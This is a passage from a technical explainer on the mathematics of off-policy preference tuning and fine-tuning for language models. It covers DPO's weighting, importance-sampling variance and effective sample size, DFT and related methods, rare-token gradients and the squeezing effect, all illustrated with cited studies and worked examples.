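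With $w = 0.9$, as on-policy data might give, $\sigma(\theta)$ is 0.74 and $\theta$ is 1.05. The model is wrong by 6 percentage points about the everyday pair and by 54 about the rare one. With $w = 0.1$, $\sigma(\theta)$ is 0.26 and $\theta$ is −1.05. The model is then wrong by 54 points about the everyday pair and by 6 about the rare one, and it makes long responses less likely everywhere, including where the judge prefers them. More data would not correct these errors, but a separate parameter for each comparison would, because the model could then fit both exactly, whatever the value of $w$.

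Even then, $w$ affects the result if training stops early. If both parameters start at zero, a first gradient step with $w = 0.9$ moves the everyday parameter nine times as far as the rare one. Longer training would close the gap, but developers usually run DPO for at most a few passes over the data.

Even a tabular policy cannot fit all the preferences exactly if no set of rewards is consistent with them. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If comparisons of C with A are nearly absent, the best fit puts A on top and implies that A beats C 85% of the time, though C actually wins 70% of the time. Leaving out comparisons of A with B instead would put B on top.

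Hu and colleagues prove more generally that when training is constrained, for example by limited capacity, early stopping or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), minimizing the DPO loss and maximizing the RLHF objective can give different policies, even when the reward is exactly right. In a test with three responses, the two policies were the same without a penalty and differed more as the penalty grew. Real DPO training always has some such constraint, so the invariance theorem describes a limit that practice doesn't reach. *Soft Preference Optimization* reports that giving more weight to pairs to which the model assigns high probability raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.8% to 61.6%, although the theorem implies that this weighting makes no difference in the limit.

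### Importance weights in deep networks

Large networks can fit almost any training set, so unlike the one-parameter model, they need not fit one example worse to fit another better. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested loss weights in such networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, multiplying the loss of one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also finds that the effect fades.

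Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its outputs. If an example has margin $m$ (how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary) and the scale has reached $c$, its weighted loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-cm} = e^{-c\,(m - \ln w/c)}$$

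A weight of $w$ therefore acts like a reduction of $(\ln w)/c$ in the margin. For a weight of 256 this is $5.5/c$, which shrinks to zero as $c$ grows. The boundary eventually depends only on where the examples lie, and the weights affect only how fast training reaches it. Xu and colleagues prove that when the examples conflict, so that a linear model can't classify all of them correctly, the weights do determine the solution on the conflicting part, as in the one-parameter example.

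The shape of the loss also contributes to the weights' fading influence. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls like $1/m^\alpha$. Multiplying this new loss by $w$ no longer amounts to a shrinking shift in the margin, and the weights keep their influence. The new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy.

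DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, has an exponential tail. With one label per pair, a large enough model can rank every training pair correctly, so correcting weights should also lose their influence if training runs very long. DPO runs are probably much too short for this to happen. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. They also found that a penalty on large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

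In the same experiments, when Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network favoured the other class even after long training, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. In off-policy preference tuning, the skew also comes from which responses the dataset contains. So the effect of a correcting weight might fade with long training while the skew remains, though experiments on image classifiers are only indirect evidence for this.

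### Cancelling the factor in supervised fine-tuning

Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning has a minimizer that depends on the mix of answers in the data. With unlimited data and a tabular policy, that minimizer is the data distribution $\mu$. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore directly test the effect of canceling the $1/\pi$ factor.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method of Wu and colleagues, multiplies each token's loss $-\log p$ by the token's probability $p$, held fixed during differentiation. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this $p$ cancels the $1/p$ in the reinforcement learning form of the gradient. The gradient becomes $-p\,\nabla\log p = -\nabla p$, so DFT maximizes each token's probability instead of its logarithm, which moves the minimum. If a sentence continues with "so" in 60% of the data and "thus" in 40%, ordinary fine-tuning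 has its minimum at those proportions, but DFT has its minimum at 100% "so". The invariance theorem for pairs doesn't apply because DFT's weight depends on which token occurred.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that already specializes in mathematics, on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.92 to 31.58 with DFT and to 18.01 with ordinary fine-tuning. DFT's advantage was smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a general model whose score rose from 1.19 to 4.65 with DFT and to 3.24 with ordinary fine-tuning.

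These gains don't show that the $1/\pi$ factor was the problem. The derivation puts $1/\pi$ on the whole response, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole responses by their probability, the average score was 15.75, slightly below the base model. Such probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method on the same model, keeping the ordinary loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2, and the average reached 32.04. In their runs, the objective equivalent to DFT scored 32.75 and ordinary fine-tuning 17.00. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving unlikely tokens less influence, which doesn't require cancelling the $1/\pi$ factor exactly.

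In mathematics, the model may lose little by ignoring these tokens. Wu and colleagues report that the tokens with the lowest probability after DFT were mostly connecting words and punctuation. In a subject that the model doesn't know, the unlikely tokens are the ones that carry new information. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of task, including puzzles with words drawn in large letters out of keyboard characters. Scores are percentages:

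| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Equivalent of DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Three other models solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles even after ordinary fine-tuning, so the contrast in the last row comes from only one model. But all four models' answers were less similar to the correct ones after training with the DFT objective than before.

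The gradient explains the failure. The gradient that raises the correct token's logit has size $1-p$ in ordinary fine-tuning and $p(1-p)$ in DFT. For a token with probability 0.8, this is 0.20 in ordinary fine-tuning and 0.16 in DFT. For a token with probability 0.01, it is 0.99 and 0.0099, so DFT learns the token a hundred times more slowly. Li, Qiu and colleagues also tried intermediate objectives with a gradient of $p^\alpha(1-p)$. Accuracy in mathematics peaked near $\alpha = 1$, which is DFT, while performance on the puzzles was best at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest value they tried.

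Other studies have similar findings. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that DFT has a smaller generalization gap but can't fit highly complex data well. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which answers that become likelier get more weight and become likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. To prevent this, it adds a KL penalty that keeps the model near a fixed reference. Another remedy, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, which *PriFT* (2026) compares with DFT, gives unlikely tokens less weight but keeps that weight from vanishing.

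Gan and colleagues also object that DFT suppresses the gradients a model needs to learn new material. Their Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) multiplies the loss by $p$ only for tokens whose probability $p$ is below the threshold $\tau$. This caps the $1/p$ factor at $1/\tau$, whereas DFT cancels the factor for every token. GFT also replaces the single demonstration with a group of eight responses, some of them the model's own, and trains on how each response's reward compares with the group's average.

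On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.66 with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.91 with the bounded factor alone, 65.97 with the groups alone and 70.50 with both. DFT, which cancels the factor, scored 64.35, about the same as bounding it. On LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, DFT fell below the base model on five of six mathematics benchmarks and full GFT beat it on all six, but the groups may account for that.

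The bound does little to answer the objection about new material. Gan and colleagues got the best accuracy with $\tau$ at about 0.7, which keeps the factor between 1 and 1.43, whereas DFT holds it at 1. Both methods weight unlikely tokens the same way, multiplying the loss of a token with probability 0.01 by 0.01. If GFT does better than DFT on a task the model barely knows, the groups would have to be the reason, but Gan and colleagues trained only on mathematics.

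## Why can a few extreme weights ruin an estimate?

Multiplying each stored response's gradient by the correcting weight $\pi/\mu$ gives the right gradient on average, but a single batch can be far off if the weights are very unequal. Suppose the policy gives a certain response 5% of the time, but it makes up only 0.1% of the data, so its weight is 50. A batch of 64 stored responses has a 94% chance of not containing that response, and the update then ignores it. If the batch contains it once, the response contributes about 16 times as much as it should. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same two outcomes for models that train on answers they wrote with hints. Most batches miss a good answer that the hints make rare, and a batch that does contain it can change the model abruptly.

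### The variance of a weighted average

Write $w = \pi/\mu$ for the correcting weight, and let $I$ be the average of some quantity $f$ over the policy's responses. The weighted estimate of $I$ from $n$ stored responses is the average of $w f$, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w^2 f^2\big] - I^2\Big)$$

The weights enter this formula squared. Their average over the data is 1, and the average of their squares is

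$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w^2] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)} = 1 + \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\mu(y))^2}{\mu(y)} = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

The last term is the *chi-squared divergence* between the policy and the data. It is zero when the two match and large when the policy often gives a response that is rare in the data.

For a gradient, the contributions of individual responses largely cancel, so $I^2$ is small compared with the average of $f^2$. If the size of the contributions is also unrelated to the weights, the variance is about $1+\chi^2$ times the variance with $n$ fresh samples from the policy. The stored responses then give about as precise an estimate as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ fresh ones. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, estimates $n/(1+\chi^2)$ because, for a large sample, its numerator is close to $n^2$ and its denominator is close to $n(1+\chi^2)$.

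In the example with responses A, B and C, the mean squared weight is about 8.1, and nearly all of it comes from A. The 10,000 stored responses therefore have an effective sample size of only about 1,230.

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can be a poor guide to how accurately a particular quantity is estimated. Suppose we want to estimate how often the policy gives C. Half of the stored responses are C, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the weighted estimate from 10,000 stored responses has a standard error of 0.000001. Sampling 10,000 responses from the policy would give a standard error of 0.0001, a hundred times as large.

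### Why long responses are worse

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so the log weight is the sum of the log ratios. Suppose each log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the policy typically gives a token about 10% more or less probability than the source of the data did. If the log ratios are independent, their variances add, and the log weight of a response with $T$ tokens has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01\,T$.

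A sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so the weight itself is approximately *log-normal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Since the weights must average 1, the mean of the log weight has to be $-\sigma^2/2$. The mean squared weight is then $e^{\sigma^2}$, and the effective share of the sample is

$$\frac{1}{1+\chi^2} = e^{-\sigma^2} = e^{-0.01\,T}$$

| Response length | Median weight | Share of the data that carries half of the total weight | Effective share of the sample |
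|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.78 | 24% | 61% |
| 200 tokens | 0.37 | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.007 | 0.08% | 0.005% |

When responses are 1,000 tokens long, about 8 in every 10,000 carry as much weight as all the others combined, even though the two models differ no more on any one token than they did when responses were 50 tokens long.

The mean squared weight grows exponentially with response length even without the log-normal approximation. If tokens are independent, it is exactly the product of the tokens' mean squared ratios. When each of these is 1.01, the product is about 7.3 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

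Real tokens are not independent, but this matters less than one might expect. The ratio averages 1 over the tokens that $\mu$ might produce next, whatever text came before, so a run of high ratios doesn't make the next one higher on average. But two models usually disagree more on some prompts than others, which increases the variance of a response's weight. If the ratio's standard deviation is 0.05 on half of the prompts and 0.132 on the other half, the average variance per token is still about 0.01, but the effective share at 200 tokens falls from 13.5% to about 6%.

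Kim and Barke report that these weights can vary so much that 32-bit arithmetic may not handle the calculation reliably. They propose a resampling method in which variance adds up over the tokens instead of multiplying, given certain stability assumptions.

### How many responses would be enough?

The number of responses calculated from the variance can be larger than necessary. Under the log-normal approximation at 1,000 tokens, the mean squared weight comes mostly from responses whose log weight is about six standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one stored response in a billion is that extreme, so an ordinary dataset contains none, and an estimate can be reasonably accurate without them.

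Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore measure the typical error instead of the squared error. The number that matters is then the KL divergence $L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, which is the average log weight over the policy's own responses. They prove that with $n = e^{L+t}$ responses, for any $t \ge 0$, the average absolute error is at most

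$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_{\pi}\big(\log w > L + t/2\big)}\right)$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ over the policy's responses and $P_\pi$ is a probability under the policy. With far fewer than $e^L$ responses, even the average of the weights, which should be 1, will probably be too low. The reason is that a typical response from the policy has a log weight near $L$. Such responses are about $e^L$ times rarer in the data than in the policy's output, so a smaller dataset will probably contain hardly any of them.

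In one of their examples, the data come from 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The required sample is about 3,700 sets of 100 flips under their formula based on the KL divergence, and 2.8 million under the one based on the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting*, a 2026 paper on rare events, explains that averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the influence of the few largest. It adds that the KL-based quantity $e^L$ never exceeds the variance-based quantity $1+\chi^2$, and that the gap between them has no upper limit because the variance can be infinite when the KL divergence is finite.

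The required number of responses grows exponentially with length. In the token example $L$ is $0.005\,T$, so doubling the length squares the required number. At 1,000 tokens the threshold $e^L$ is only 148, but *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than this threshold because its bounds also include the chance that the log weight strays from its average. Here the log weight has a standard deviation of 3.2, and adding one standard deviation to $L$ raises the number to 3,500 responses. At 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a record of an agent's work, the threshold is about $5\times10^{21}$.

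Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, finds that the KL and chi-squared divergences, which are asymmetric, give sharper lower limits on the necessary sample size than two symmetric measures, total variation and Hellinger distance. Asymmetry suits this problem because responses that the policy often gives but the data lack can make the estimate badly wrong, while stored responses that the policy never gives only waste part of the sample.

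### Near-violations of positivity

Statisticians usually define positivity more strictly than "every probability is above zero". Liu and colleagues require the probabilities to stay above a fixed positive constant. A softmax model has no useful constant of this kind because long responses have such tiny probabilities. Liu and colleagues also distinguish structural violations, caused by systematic differences between the groups, from random violations, which occur by chance in a finite sample. Discarding unlikely tokens during sampling can cause a structural violation, which more data from the same sampler won't fix.

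When probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero, an estimate may approach the right answer very slowly, even though unlimited data may determine it. The error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, show that an estimator loses this rate if it needs arbitrarily large weights to determine the answer, and warn of numerical instability and large standard errors as a result.

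How slowly the estimate converges depends on how many probabilities lie near zero. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) describes this with a tail index $\gamma_0$, where the share of cases whose probability of being observed is below $x$ shrinks roughly like $x^{\gamma_0-1}$ as $x$ approaches zero. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\gamma_0$ is 2. When $\gamma_0$ is at least 2, the weighted average is approximately normal in large samples. Below 2, its variance is infinite and its error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. With $\gamma_0 = 1.5$, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

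The errors also follow a *Lévy stable* distribution instead of a normal one. This distribution has heavy tails and is usually lopsided, so standard confidence intervals are wrong even in large samples. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, fails too. Ma and Wang instead recompute the estimate on much smaller subsets drawn without replacement.

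One analysis of a job-training programme from the 1970s compares 185 trainees with 1,157 people from a general survey. To make the survey group resemble the trainees, it gives each member a weight of $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the estimated probability that someone with the same characteristics was a trainee. Five members have an $e$ above 0.96, so each has a weight of at least 24. Their weights add up to at least 120, while those of the whole survey group should add up to about 185. The estimated gain in yearly earnings is \$1,451, with a 95% interval from −\$1,763 to \$2,739. A randomized experiment had put the gain at \$1,794.

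### When the effective sample size looks healthy

The effective sample size computed from a sample is also an estimate, and it depends on large weights that the sample is likely to miss. For 10,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, the log-normal formula gives an effective sample size of 0.45. The computed value can't fall below 1 and will usually be well above 1, because the data won't contain the extreme weights that make the true figure so low.

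Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the computed effective sample size fails completely. Suppose $\mu$ chooses evenly among a million responses, while the policy gives one of them half of the time and spreads the other half over the rest. The favoured response has a weight of about 500,000, and every other response has a weight of about 0.5. A sample of 1,000 responses from $\mu$ has a 99.9% chance of missing the favoured response. If it does, all its weights are equal and the computed effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though the sample lacks the response that the policy gives half of the time. The true effective share, $1/(1+\chi^2)$, is about one in 250,000.

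Estimating the variance from the same data has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every policy and every dataset, at which the estimated variance will probably fall below the tolerance. An estimate would therefore probably pass a test based on this variance at that size, however far the policy is from the data. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large (about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the objection is theoretical. But in the coin example, the estimated error also stayed fairly small throughout, which gave a false impression of accuracy. They have no proof that measures based on rescaled weights fail in the same way.

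### Checking the weights

The simplest check on the million-response example is the mean weight, which should be 1 but is 0.5 in the sample that misses the favoured response. In inverse probability weighting, the weights first need *stabilizing*, which here means multiplying them by the overall share of cases observed. In the town survey, this turns the weights of 2 and 10 into 0.6 and 3, which average 1 over the forms returned. A mean well below 1 suggests that important cases are missing, but a mean near 1 doesn't prove that none are. Like the correction, the check requires the actual probabilities under $\mu$, and it doesn't work if the weights have been rescaled to average 1.

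A second check is the largest weight's share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend averaging this share over repeated samples and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. If the share is 1%, the computed effective sample size is at least 100. For random paths on a 10-by-10 grid, the average share was above 20% with 1,000 paths and tiny with 100,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that accurate estimates require a small share, but a small share ensures accuracy only under further conditions. In the million-response example, the largest share is 0.1% and the estimate is still inaccurate.

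The shape of the tail provides a third check. In Ma and Wang's setting, the proportion of weights above $x$ falls like $x^{-\gamma_0}$, so if the variance is finite, doubling $x$ should divide the number of weights above it by at least four. In the token example, going from 20 to 40 at 200 tokens divides the number by about five, but going from 148 to 296 at 1,000 tokens divides it by only 2.2. The log-normal distribution has finite variance, and the number falls faster at larger $x$, but over the range that 10,000 responses can show, the weights at 1,000 tokens look as if their variance is infinite.

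Weights in language-model research can also be harmless. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, changing one intermediate value in each and checking whether the model's answer changed correctly. Some studies run such tests only on problems the model first answered correctly, which here would leave 515. To make those 515 represent all 1,000, Pan and Pan weighted each by the inverse of the estimated probability of a correct answer, given the problem's number of editable steps.

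The mean weight was 1.95 and the largest was 3.83. Multiplying the mean by the 51.5% of problems answered correctly gives 1.00, as it should. The largest weight made up about 0.4% of the total, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. The weights stayed small because each depended only on the number of steps, from 1 to 11, rather than on a product over hundreds of tokens, and even at 11 steps the estimated probability of a correct answer was 26%.

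Even so, the weighted estimate was biased. The model responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and 58.1% of the 515, and weighting lowered the 58.1% only to 56.4%. The weights adjusted for the number of steps, but problems with the same number of steps still differed in ways that affected both the original answer and the response to the change.

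## When do rare responses dominate training?

In ordinary off-policy training, a rare response's influence depends on how often it appears in the data and how strongly each appearance moves the model. Off-policy data makes rare responses appear more often, and the implicit weight $\mu/\pi$ measures this increase. The effect of each appearance depends on the softmax and has an upper limit. Because ordinary off-policy training doesn't multiply anything by $\pi/\mu$, a rare response can't dominate it the way one extreme weight dominates a weighted average.

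### How hard a rare token pulls

Suppose training raises the log-probability of token $k$. The derivative with respect to that token's own logit is $1-\pi_k$, and with respect to any other token's logit it is minus that token's probability, $-\pi_n$. The length of this gradient is

$$\|\nabla_z \log \pi_k\| = \sqrt{(1-\pi_k)^2 + \sum_{n\neq k}\pi_n^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi_k)$$

because the other probabilities add up to $1-\pi_k$, so their squares add up to at most $(1-\pi_k)^2$. The length is also at least $1-\pi_k$. A token with probability 0.99 has a gradient of at most 0.014, a token with probability 0.01 at most 1.40, and a one-in-a-billion token at most 1.41. Rare tokens therefore pull about a hundred times as hard as near-certain ones, but a one-in-a-billion token pulls hardly harder than a one-in-a-hundred token.

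The same limit applies to whole responses. Suppose every token in one of the earlier 200-token responses has probability 0.8, and every token in the other has probability 0.7. Summing $1-\pi$ over the tokens gives 40 for the first and 60 for the second, so the second response pulls only about 1.5 times as hard, although it is about 400 billion times less likely.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove upper and lower bounds on the gradient at every layer of the network, both proportional to $1-\pi$. The upper bound also includes the product of the largest factors by which each later layer can scale a gradient, and the lower bound includes the product of the smallest. If these factors differ by two per layer, the bounds are about a billion times apart after 30 layers, so the theorem alone can't show that rare tokens produce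 larger gradients deep in the network. Their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are more convincing, since the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-\pi$.

One experiment trained a model on logic puzzles with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To see which tokens mattered, the experiment compared an update using only tokens with a probability below 0.25 with an update using only tokens above 0.75. The low-probability update changed the probabilities of all tokens in nearly the same pattern as a full update. It changed the probabilities of the high-probability tokens more than the high-probability update did, although it didn't train on them. In full updates, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens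 that should have become more likely did.

Yang and colleagues used on-policy data, so their result shows that rare tokens can dominate an update even when the policy and the data match. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every position, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. The unlikely token makes up 5% of on-policy data, but each appearance pulls 19 times as hard as the likely token, so it supplies half the total pull. If another model wrote the data and used the unlikely token 15% of the time, that token would supply 77% of the pull. Off-policy data should therefore strengthen the effect, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

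This kind of dominance isn't always harmful. Yang and colleagues gave less weight to unlikely tokens, down to 70% of full weight for the rarest, which improved a 3-billion-parameter model's puzzle results by 35.9%. On mathematics, the same kind of adjustment raised average scores by only about one point. Stronger or weaker adjustments on the puzzles could do worse than none.

### DPO's coefficient through training

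DPO's coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair. Each small step then increases $\Delta$, the separation between the two responses, by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since the gradients enter squared, a pair that pulls 1.5 times as hard separates 2.25 times as fast, and its coefficient also shrinks sooner. Rare pairs thus tend to have the most influence early on.

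Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *P2-DPO* that the gradient vanishes, but this overlooks the equal starting coefficient. They also argue that a model cannot learn a chosen response that the reference almost never gives, because the KL divergence becomes infinite as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ approaches zero. The divergence is infinite only when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is exactly zero, which a softmax never reaches. Raising a response's probability from $10^{-31}$ to 1% adds $0.01\times\ln 10^{29}$, or about 0.67, to the KL divergence.

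A weaker version of their argument holds. In DPO's exact solution with $\beta=0.1$, multiplying a response's probability by $10^{29}$ requires a reward about 6.7 higher than the model's usual responses get. A judge would have to prefer it to those responses about 99.9% of the time. So the model can learn from a very unlikely chosen response, but DPO's optimal policy will seldom generate that response unless it is far better than the alternatives.

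Rejected responses have the opposite problem, because the coefficient may shrink too slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to a tenth of its starting value only when $\Delta$ reaches 29, at which point training has made the rejected response about 4 trillion ($e^{29}$) times less likely relative to the chosen one. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) tracked the average coefficient on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. It fell by 43.5% for Pythia-410M, a small open model, but by only 3.7% for LLaMA-7B. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise finds that in vision-language models the coefficient often fails to suppress the gradient from "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small.

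DPO on stored pairs pushes down the probability of a rejected response in every pass over the data, even after the response has become rare. If the policy were trained on its own samples instead, such a response would stop appearing in the training data.

### Do rejected responses get a larger gradient?

In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) consider a pair in which the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$, so the loss is five times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen one's. They conclude that the training signal on the rejected response is five times as strong, although they note that the gradients with respect to the log-probabilities are equal in size.

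Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and in this example the probabilities actually change by amounts that point the other way. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that DPO changes the logits of the two responses by equal and opposite amounts, if each response has its own logit and the logits' gradients are equally long and at right angles. If the step is a small $\delta$, the two probabilities change by

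$$0.10\,(1 - 0.08)\,\delta = 0.092\,\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02\,(-1 - 0.08)\,\delta = -0.0216\,\delta$$

where 0.08 is the difference between the two probabilities and comes from renormalizing the softmax. The chosen response gains more than four times as much probability as the rejected one loses. In log-probability the changes are $0.92\,\delta$ and $-1.08\,\delta$, so the rejected response does fall slightly faster, but nowhere near five times as fast.

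Ma and colleagues nevertheless regard the unequal slopes as the root cause of DPO's weaknesses. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, they compared DPO's updates with those of a loss that has equal slopes, which they take to represent reinforcement learning. When pairs came evenly from all 100 responses, DPO pushed hardest on responses far from both the model's usual output and the best answers. When pairs came from the model's own distribution, the two methods behaved similarly. DPO's slopes are unequal in both cases, which suggests that the mismatch between data and policy matters more. The simulation only calculates the direction of the updates and doesn't train a model.

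To equalize the slopes, AdaDPO multiplies the chosen response's term by the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, each measured relative to the reference. In practice, Chen and colleagues compute this ratio per token and cap it at 2. At the first step, the ratio is 1 for every pair, however rare its responses, so AdaDPO starts identical to DPO. Later, it strengthens the chosen response's gradient in pairs the model has already learned to separate.

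The AdaDPO experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a stronger model judges the answers, AdaDPO's best length-adjusted win rate was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO, and it did better in 13 of the 16 combinations. DPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions. Extra weight on chosen responses may well help, but these results provide little evidence about the effect of rarity.

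*3D-Properties* uses the unequal slopes to explain three changes during DPO training: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, learning degrades into only suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. It tests this explanation on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses: 4 chosen, 4 rejected and 2 that never appear in the data. Responses start at a probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. The chosen responses became more likely at first and less likely later, while the unseen ones became more likely. These changes were mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, and the best response then peaked at about 0.6.

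However, the probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1. With all eight trained responses at 0.12, the two unseen ones share 4% of the probability, but with all eight at 0.02 they share 84%. The off-policy condition therefore also starts with a model that strongly favours responses outside the dataset. This may be realistic, but the experiment can't separate the effect of rare training responses from that of a model favouring unseen ones.

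Some evidence for the second of the three changes doesn't depend on slopes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the chosen and rejected parts of the gradient in off-policy DPO. At first, the chosen part moves the model toward its final state and the rejected part opposes that movement. Later, the two reverse roles.

### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a rare response can also change the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model continues "The film was" with one of five words, and one large training step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of a rejected word $l$. The step subtracts $1-\pi_l$ from the logit of $l$ and adds $\pi_n$ to the logit of every other word $n$. The table gives the resulting probabilities when the rejected word is the least likely of the five and when it is the most likely.

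| Word | Before | After rejecting "dull" | After rejecting "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 70% | 80.5% | 59.8% |
| great | 20% | 13.9% | 28.2% |
| fine | 5% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| fun | 4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| dull | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Rejecting "good" makes every other word more likely, as expected, but rejecting "dull" makes "good" more likely and everything else less likely. "Dull" could lose at most one percentage point, yet "good" gained more than ten, nearly all of it from words that were not rejected. Ren (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that builds on earlier work with Danica Sutherland.

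For a small step $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of any other word $i$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. Here it is 0.534, so rejecting "dull" lowers every other word with a probability below 0.524, which means all except "good". If all five words had a probability of 0.2, rejecting one would raise the other four. Squeezing therefore requires both an unlikely rejected token and a dominant alternative. Extreme rarity adds little to squeezing, just as it adds little to the gradient. If "dull" had a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the threshold would rise only from 0.524 to about 0.55, even if "good" gained all the probability that "dull" lost.

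A DPO pair doesn't always have this effect. If the chosen response has "fine" and the rejected one has "dull" after the same text, the terms in $\pi_n$ cancel. DPO then raises the logit of "fine", lowers that of "dull" by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged, so "good" becomes slightly less likely. After the two responses diverge, the terms no longer cancel, because no token in the chosen response follows the same text as a token in the rejected one. The network's shared parameters can then spread the squeeze to other texts, including the chosen response.

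Squeezing may also occur in on-policy reinforcement learning. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model with GRPO and counted the problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This number didn't rise steadily with training, which they attribute to squeezing. But it would also stall if the model couldn't solve the remaining problems, so the result is only indirect evidence of squeezing.

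### Weakening the push on rare rejected responses

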